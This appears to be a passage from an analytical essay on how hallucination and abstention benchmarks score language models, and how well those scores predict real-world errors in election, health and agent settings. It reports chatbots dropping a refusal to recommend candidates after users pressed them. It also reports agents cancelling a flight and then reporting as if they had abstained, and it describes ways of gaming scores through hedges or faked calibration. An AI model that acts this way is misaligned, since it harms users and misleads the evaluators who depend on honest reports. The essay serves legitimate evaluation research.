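Accuracy and net score rank the four models in the same order, so this comparison can't show which predicts rank better. Both rank o3 above GPT-5-main, although o3 had almost twice as many replies with a major error. Net score reflects the gap between GPT-5-thinking and o3 slightly better. The two models are one point apart on accuracy and seven on net score, and o3 had 4.6 times as many replies with a major error as GPT-5-thinking.

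An error rate isn't quite what a penalised score should predict, though, because the score also credits right answers. The number of correct claims makes it possible to estimate the benefit per reply. GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per reply, and 4.5% of all its claims were false, which implies about 0.34 false claims per reply. If each correct claim is worth one point and each false one costs *L*, the benefit per reply is roughly:

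| Model | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5-main | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 3.8 | −2.3 |

At a penalty of 3, the models rank in the same order as on SimpleQA, whether SimpleQA is ranked by accuracy or by net score. At 1, only GPT-5-main and GPT-4o change places. At 9, o3 drops from second to last, which neither SimpleQA score predicts, even if SimpleQA is rescored with a penalty of 9. So the closed-book results predict the order fairly well when the penalty for errors is moderate, but accuracy predicts it as well as the net score does. The calculation treats all claims as equally valuable, which favors models that pad their replies.

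Even where the scores rank the models correctly, their size is misleading. With a penalty of 3, all four models score far below the always-abstain baseline on SimpleQA, which would suggest that users are better off without them. But on ChatGPT traffic, all four show a clear positive benefit with the same penalty.

### Models on which the two scores disagree

A comparison can show whether accuracy or the net score better predicts reliability only if the two scores rank the models differently. The GPT-5 system card has five such models, which OpenAI also tested on long answers from LongFact and FActScore. The last column gives the range of their false-claim rates across the three sets of questions with search on, taken from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table's hallucination rate is calculated as in AA-Omniscience.

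| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA net score | SimpleQA hallucination rate | False claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 15 | 89% | at most 2.1% |
| o3 | 54% | 8 | 100% | at least 3.1% |
| o4-mini | 24% | −51 | 99% | at least 3.1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | −4 | 33% | at most 2.1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | −20 | 35% | at most 2.1% |

The net score correctly ranks o4-mini below the two small GPT-5 models, which made fewer false claims, whereas accuracy ranks it above them. But both scores put o3 well above the small GPT-5 models, even though it made more false claims than they did. GPT-5-thinking-nano answered very few questions correctly from memory, but it was more reliable than o3 once it could search.

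The hallucination rate separates the two groups completely. This fits the idea that search supplies the knowledge, so the remaining errors depend on how readily a model makes things up. However, the groups are also two generations of OpenAI models. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to make fewer factual errors in long, open-ended answers. That training could have reduced false claims directly and separately increased abstentions on SimpleQA, which we can't rule out with only five models from one company.

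### What newer system cards report

The comparison is hard to extend to newer models because OpenAI's measurements have changed. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and found GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The trade site Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false and 5.8% of its replies had a major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

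In GPT-5 Thinking's own card, 4.5% of the model's claims were false and 4.8% of its replies had a major error. In the newer figures, one rate is much lower and the other is higher, so the tests can't be equivalent, and only comparisons within a card are safe. The newer figures also come from unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.2 announcement that the models used search and the highest reasoning setting available, and that other models, which can make mistakes themselves, detected the errors.

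The hallucination sections of the system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cover conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these conversations are far higher than production error rates and aren't estimates of them.

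Comparing models on flagged conversations can also be unfair. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. On the prompts where users caught the first model in an error, its error rate is 100% and the second model's would be about 10%, so the second would look ten times as reliable even though the two are equally reliable overall. OpenAI took the conversations from users of its earlier models, so this effect probably favours a new model to some extent. The newest OpenAI models therefore have no published production error rate to compare with a closed-book score.

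### AA-Omniscience against HalluHard

Three models have both a score on the first version of AA-Omniscience and a HalluHard result without search. HalluHard requires long, cited answers, which makes it closer to real use than a test of short questions, though it still isn't real use. The table also includes each model's error rate on the AA-Omniscience questions it answered, calculated from the other published figures.

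| Model | AA-Omniscience net score | AA-Omniscience accuracy | Wrong among answers given | HalluHard failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | about 44% | 61.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | about −6 | 16% | about 58% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | about −10 | 39% | about 56% | 64.8% |

Accuracy ranks the three models in the same order as HalluHard, but the net score doesn't. Haiku scored above GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience because it abstained more often, but its long answers failed much more often. The two tests used different reasoning settings for GPT-5. With only three models, a rank correlation would mean little, since swapping two adjacent models changes it from 1 to 0.5.

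The error rate among answers given also puts the models in the right order, although GPT-5 and Haiku are very close on it. This makes sense because HalluHard measures failures among the claims a model makes and gives no credit for claims the model leaves out. The error rate among answers given is the more relevant figure from the test for a user who cares mainly about how much of what they read is wrong.

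Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for a different trio, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, favour the net score. Under the closed rubric, GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Opus, but Opus was 2 points ahead on net score and had the lower failure rate on HalluHard. HalluHard also ranked Opus above Gemini, but neither score did. This is weak support for the net score at best, because GPT-5 and Opus were nearly tied on it. The two trios share two models, yet the better predictor differs between them, which shows how easily the result of such a small comparison can change.

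### Election questions

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions from real voters before the American midterms in November 2026. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have missed the chance to register.

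According to Artificial Analysis, Claude models ranked second and third on net score and had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at about that time. Someone who relied on either score would probably not have expected Claude to do so badly in the voting test. The test therefore counts against closed-book scores in general rather than in favour of accuracy. The comparison is imprecise because the published rates are for products such as Claude and ChatGPT, not particular model versions.

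Anthropic's explanation for the high error rate is that IFPG ran part of its research through an interface for developers, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those from the ordinary website and found them similar. That comparison was an internal study, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the high error rate also applies to voters who use the website.

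Arena's audit of real conversations also found OpenAI's newest models generally more factual than Anthropic's, but ChatGPT did worse in other election tests. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes a test by the think tank Demos during Scotland's 2026 election. Demos asked five AI services 75 questions and found factual errors in 34.1% of all replies and 46.2% of ChatGPT's. The errors included invented candidates and wrong election dates. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

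These tests used different questions, countries, dates and definitions of an error, so the percentages aren't comparable. But ChatGPT did well in one test and badly in another, so there may be no single reliability ranking of chatbots for a benchmark to predict. A score could predict how reliable a chatbot is on American voting rules but not on Scottish ones.

An error count also doesn't measure how harmful the errors are. In the midterm results, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, voting on the wrong day or skipping a required step. A net score deducts one point for each error, harmful or not.

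NPR tested how firmly chatbots decline to recommend political candidates. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini all declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list matching a voter's stated views, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one within two or three prompts. The chatbots had refused on principle, not for lack of knowledge, but the test shows that a first reply may reveal little about what a persistent user will eventually get, and most abstention tests stop at the first reply.

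### Answers that go out of date

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of tests that repeat the same questions every day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff questioned leading chatbots for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies on factual accuracy, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

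Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases they were also clearly inconsistent.

Most abstention-aware tests would miss these problems. SimpleQA's questions have answers that shouldn't change, so a model can score well even if it can't detect outdated information. A model trained on last year's benefit rate may assign it high confidence, and a confidence threshold would then not filter it out. A stable benchmark score also doesn't mean that individual answers are stable, which matters to a person who asks a question only once. Jackson and colleagues found that scores on AA-Omniscience barely changed over ten runs, but a model could answer different questions correctly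 each time and still get the same total.

Twenty-two questions are too few to rank models precisely, but repeating them could show whether a model abstains on the days when it would otherwise be wrong.

### Health tests without patients

Developers sometimes check whether one test predicts another. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, has a version for clinical use called HealthBench Professional. OpenAI says that gains on this version have predicted gains on the company's other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions have. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the Professional score rose from 60.5 to 64.7, while the score on an older version, HealthBench Consensus, stayed at 95.5, which is too close to the maximum for the test to predict much.

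The outcomes in this comparison are results on other tests, not patients' health. OpenAI's long mental-health conversations also use simulated users. A real patient might leave out an important symptom, misunderstand a correct answer or ignore advice to see a doctor. Two models with the same score could differ in how well they ask for missing details, which short factual questions don't measure. Longer replies can also score higher because they have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI deducts points from replies of more than 2,000 characters.

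### Abstaining on predictions about real customers

One company has compared an abstaining model's answers with real-world outcomes. Squoosh sells AI predictions of A/B tests, in which a business shows two versions of a web page to different customers to see which sells more. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a system that uses 16 to 20 votes from Gemini 3 Flash to pick the winner from screenshots. The system abstains if the votes are too evenly split.

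Dooskin measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives results for tests in which the real difference between the pages was statistically significant.

| Rule | Share of all tests answered | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 0.108 | −0.049 to 0.264 |
| Answer if the vote margin is at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.311 | 0.025 to 0.555 |
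| Answer only if the votes are unanimous | 25% | 0.165 | −0.151 to 0.492 |

Abstaining on about half the tests appeared to improve the remaining predictions, but the margin of 0.6 was one of several that Dooskin tried on the same data. Dooskin then preregistered a plan and tested the unanimity rule on 109 new cases. The system answered 33 of them, about the share expected, but kappa was −0.100, slightly below chance, so its apparent skill did not carry over to the new cases.

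The new cases also show that a model with no skill can get a positive net score if one answer is usually right. The system got 25 of its 33 predictions right and 8 wrong, which gives it 17 points with a penalty of 1 per error, well above the always-abstain baseline. But the new version of the page had won in 31 of those 33 tests, so someone who always picked it would have earned 29 points without looking at the screenshots. This is less of a problem for open factual questions, where no single guess is likely to succeed, but many decisions at work are choices between two options.

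Consistency did not protect against error. On 31 tests that an earlier run had also covered, the unanimous predictions matched the earlier ones every time. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes carry about as much information as two independent ones, because the same model tends to repeat the same assumption. This is a reason to be cautious about any system that treats agreement between a model's own answers as evidence that they are right, including the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested.

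Dooskin considers the new result inconclusive rather than a refutation, because 33 predictions are too few to detect an effect of the expected size. Dooskin estimates that a proper test would need at least 140 unanimous predictions. Squoosh has registered a plan for a further test on about 300 cases from a business partner.

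## Can the scores be gamed, and who should set the penalty?

A developer can raise a poor net score by making a model abstain more, but abstaining alone can't raise it above zero. The choice of penalty matters more, because it can change which model ranks first.

### Answering nothing

When AA-Omniscience launched, a model that answered no questions would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that no real model came close. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Deducting half a point per error, as they suggest, would also help, because a model would then score above 0 if more than a third of its answers were right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, would have scored about 5 instead of −6.

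A model can no longer get near the top by abstaining, since the three leaders in November 2026 scored between 46 and 54, but abstaining still helps weak models. MiniCPM5-1B, the tiny model with a hallucination rate of 1%, has a net score of −1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Allowing for rounding, the two figures imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Similar-sized models that guessed scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining "the more honest posture", and users are better off with no answer than with many false ones. But the model's score shows only that it rarely guesses, since it answered almost none of the questions correctly.

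The hallucination rate on its own is easier to misread. A user on MiniCPM5-1B's download page asked why the model was beating far larger ones and called it "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". OpenBMB, its Chinese developer, replied that a small model can get such a result by often declining to answer, and advised reading the hallucination rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

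MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same lab, is a harder case. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from figures in a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | about 20% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 16% | about 69% | −53 |

Qwen answers twice as many questions correctly but scores 41 points lower, because its 8 extra right answers per 100 questions come with about 49 extra wrong ones. Neither model is fit to answer such questions from memory, and Qwen is the better choice only for users to whom a wrong answer does less than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

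A model that declines to answer every question scores higher in the Intelligence Index than under the net score, because Artificial Analysis counts avoiding hallucination separately from accuracy in the index. Such a model never hallucinates, so it gets the full 5 points for that part. GPT-5's launch results would have earned only 4.85 points from the two parts together, even though it got 39% of the questions right. The advantage is small in an index whose leader has 65 points, but using the net score instead would remove it.

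Another solution is to test each model on matched pairs of tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs for AI agents. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent stop, such as two records that disagree about which version of a document is approved. The agent gets credit only if it acts on the sound task and stops on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability *a* passes a pair with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

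Liu and colleagues also check what the agent did, as well as its final message. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that they couldn't rebook it, and then reported the problem. Their final message looked like an abstention, even though the traveller had already lost the seat.

Pairing works only when the test's designers know which tasks a model should decline. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates questions that only some models can answer from questions that no model could answer, such as the current time in a town when the model has no tools. AA-Omniscience uses the first kind, so its designers can't say in advance when a particular model should abstain.

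### Choosing the penalty

A penalty of one point sets the threshold for answering at 50%, which Kalai and colleagues call "not uniformly appropriate". Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. In a quiz where errors do no harm, it should answer. But if the question is about a drug dose, a wrong answer might do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 99%. With the matching penalty of 99 points, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 99 = −39. Under the net score, which deducts only one point for an error, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2.

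A single penalty may not suit every wrong answer, even to the same question. Overstating an elevator's load limit could kill people, while understating it is usually only inconvenient.

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its published rules for its models, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the rules don't settle how large the penalty should be.

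However, the size of the penalty can determine which model ranks first. Ravikumar rescored the first SimpleQA results, from 2024, with penalties of 1 and 2. The table shows five of the eight models and adds the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at *L* = 0.5 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
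| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 5.1 | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's o1-preview leads the models at penalties of 0.5 and 1 but falls to fifth at 2, where Claude 3 Sonnet comes first after attempting only a quarter of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes o1-preview at a penalty of about 1.15, so raising the usual one-point penalty slightly would have changed the leader. A model that always abstained would outscore all eight models at penalties of 1 and 2, because none of them got more than 47% of its attempted answers right.

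Evaluators have four main ways to handle the choice:

| Approach | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed penalty | Counts of right, wrong and abstained answers | It suits only one level of risk |
| Several penalties, applied afterwards | The same counts | The model can't adjust its caution |
| Penalties stated in the prompt | A new run for each penalty | Users rarely state one |
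| A risk-coverage curve | An answer and a confidence figure for every question | Users may have no way to set the cut-off |

Applying several penalties afterwards takes little effort and shows the trade-off. Ravikumar points out that any sensible set of rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions amounts to a single threshold, so a range of thresholds covers every case. A model scores higher than it would by always abstaining as long as the penalty is below its ratio of right to wrong answers. In November 2026, that ratio was about 13 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 3 for Claude Fable 5.1. But these figures describe each model at one level of caution, and either model might answer fewer questions if its prompt included a warning that errors were heavily penalized.

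Users rarely give a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, but the operator of a service can give one for them. A hospital could put it in the instructions that accompany every question, and a test that states the penalty in the prompt would show whether the model follows such instructions. This test is less relevant to someone who types a question into an ordinary chatbot, because the model must then judge for itself how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each question could measure that judgement, though they admit that assessing different harms is difficult.

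A risk-coverage curve lets an operator who can filter answers by confidence choose the level of caution after the evaluation. It is less useful to chatbot users, who have to accept the level the developer has chosen.

The penalty should therefore come from whoever knows how much harm an error would do, usually the operator or the user. A leaderboard still needs a default ranking, but its maintainers can also publish rankings under other penalties. They should fix all the penalties before seeing the results, since a developer who chooses the penalty afterwards can favour its own model.

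### Hedged answers

People often say "probably X, but check", which gives an answer and a warning together. Three-way grading has no category for this, so the result can depend on the wording. AA-Omniscience's original instructions reserve "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, say the model doesn't know, or ask for more context or tools. Here is how they would probably apply to the question about the "fake barns" thought experiment, whose correct answer is Carl Ginet:

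| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Carl Ginet, but check | Correct | 1 |
| Probably Alvin Goldman, but check | Incorrect | −1 |
| I don't know, but it could have been Carl Ginet | Not attempted | 0 |
| I don't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman | Not attempted | 0 |

A user learns much the same from "probably Goldman" as from "it could have been Goldman", but only "probably Goldman" loses a point. A developer could exploit this by training a model to put "I don't know" before its weakest guesses. Users would still see the wrong names, but the model would lose no points for them. It would also gain none for correct guesses. The test's prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer, which should keep such replies rare.

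SimpleQA avoids this loophole by marking a false answer wrong even when it is hedged, but that also discourages useful warnings that an answer may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Evaluators can test whether a model's hedges are useful by counting hedged answers separately. If 40% of the hedged answers are wrong but only 5% of the plain ones are, users can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. Hedged answers that are wrong as often as plain ones don't help with this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the related point that a model which hedges on every reply gives no useful signal.

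### Faults in the grading and the questions

Grading errors matter more as the penalty rises. When a grader marks a right answer wrong, the model loses 1 + *L* points, which is one point on plain accuracy, two on net score and ten at a penalty of 9.

The definition of an abstention can matter even more. Moon calculated two scores for OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%. For one, a grading model judged which replies were abstentions. For the other, a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a suitable phrase. The scores differed by 0.309 points per question, and the definition accounted for 0.273 of that. Two of Moon's main conclusions also changed when a simple matching program replaced the grading model, although the program agreed with hand-checked labels much less often than the grading model did.

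AA-Omniscience's original grading instructions contradict themselves. They require numbers to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, yet in one example a height of 1.75 metres counts as correct when the reference is 1.73. In another, "100.2 million" counts as correct for "100 million", while in a third, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. These inconsistencies probably affect few questions, but the grader must decide which example to follow.

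Reference answers can also be wrong. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that sensibly abstains on a faulty question scores lower than one that repeats the mistake in the answer key.

A grader may also favour models from its own developer. GPT-5's low launch score can't rule this out for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, because a Google model graded the answers at launch and an OpenAI model grades them now.

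The best evidence for the test is its consistency. Scores barely changed over repeated runs, and Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions.

The correlation between public and private scores shows that they are consistent, but both could still be wrong in the same way. The two sets of questions share a grader, a reliance on English and a prompt that encourages abstention, so a bias from any of these would affect both sets and leave the correlation high. A high correlation is also easier to get because the models differ so much in ability.

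Repeated runs also use the same questions, so they don't show how much a score depends on which questions the test includes. If the 3,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.1 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1.5 for Claude Fable 5.1. The two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore easily come from the choice of questions.

### Unneeded abstentions

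An abstention scores zero whether the model would have answered correctly or not. A user who would have received a correct answer has to look elsewhere, and may find a worse source or give up.

Suppose two models each get 85% of their attempted answers right, but the first abstains on 5% of questions and the second on 40%. Per 100 questions, the first model gives about 81 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and the second gives 51 right and 9 wrong. Someone who saw only the 85% would not know that the second model gives about 30 fewer right answers.

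Some groups may lose more answers than others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that often abstains on medical questions in Swahili. If 5% of a test were in Swahili and the model would get half of those questions right by trying, then at a penalty of 1 its overall score would be the same whether it answered all of them or none. At a penalty of 3, answering none would raise its score. Swahili speakers could therefore get no answers at all without the overall score falling.

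More frequent abstention in one language is fair if the model has less knowledge in that language. To check this, Ravikumar recommends comparing the accuracy of attempted answers across languages on questions of equal difficulty. Suppose the model attempts 80% of English questions and gets 90% of those right, but attempts only 40% of Swahili questions. If it gets 70% of the attempted Swahili questions right, a lack of knowledge probably explains much of its abstention. If it gets 98% right, it may be abstaining on Swahili questions that it would have answered in English.

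This check can mislead, because an average doesn't show how reliable the least certain answers are. A model could apply the same threshold in both languages and still have a higher average in Swahili if high-confidence answers made up a larger share of its attempts there. Making the model answer the questions it declined would be a more direct test.

The Swahili example is hypothetical, and current leaderboards can't show whether it happens. Artificial Analysis tests models in 16 languages, including Swahili, but with a multiple-choice test that gives no credit for abstaining. Its main index, which includes AA-Omniscience, is in English.

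### What a score report should contain

Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks count abstentions separately, report their frequency, group questions by whether a model could be expected to answer them, publish calibration alongside accuracy, and audit subgroups. Ravikumar argues that these reforms are necessary to close the reliability gap, but concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through training without these reforms. The argument that they are necessary rests partly on a conjecture that such training doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. Even if that conjecture is false, the proposals would make scores easier to interpret.

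Scores under these proposals would not be comparable with old ones, so benchmarks would need to publish both for a while. The proposals also cover only questions with a definite answer, and Ravikumar leaves long replies and conversations as an open problem.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result reported with a calibration score. They checked public reports for models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none that reported calibration, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Developers could game calibration too, by training a model to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that answers only easy questions can also look better calibrated than one that attempts hard ones, so calibration scores need to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

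A report that dealt with these objections would include:

- the numbers of right, wrong, partially correct and abstained answers, broken down by subject, language and difficulty
- scores at several penalties, with the always-abstain baseline for comparison
- the exact prompt, tools and settings, with results for other wordings and stated thresholds
- the model's best guesses on the questions it declined, to show how many right answers it withheld
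- its confidence in each answer, with a risk-coverage curve
- the error rates of hedged and plain answers
- the grader's agreement with people on abstentions as well as correctness, and the margin of error from the choice of questions

Evaluators already have the counts, so they could publish them and the scores at several penalties with almost no extra work. Collecting best guesses and testing alternative prompts require extra runs, and a reliable subgroup breakdown requires enough questions in each language.
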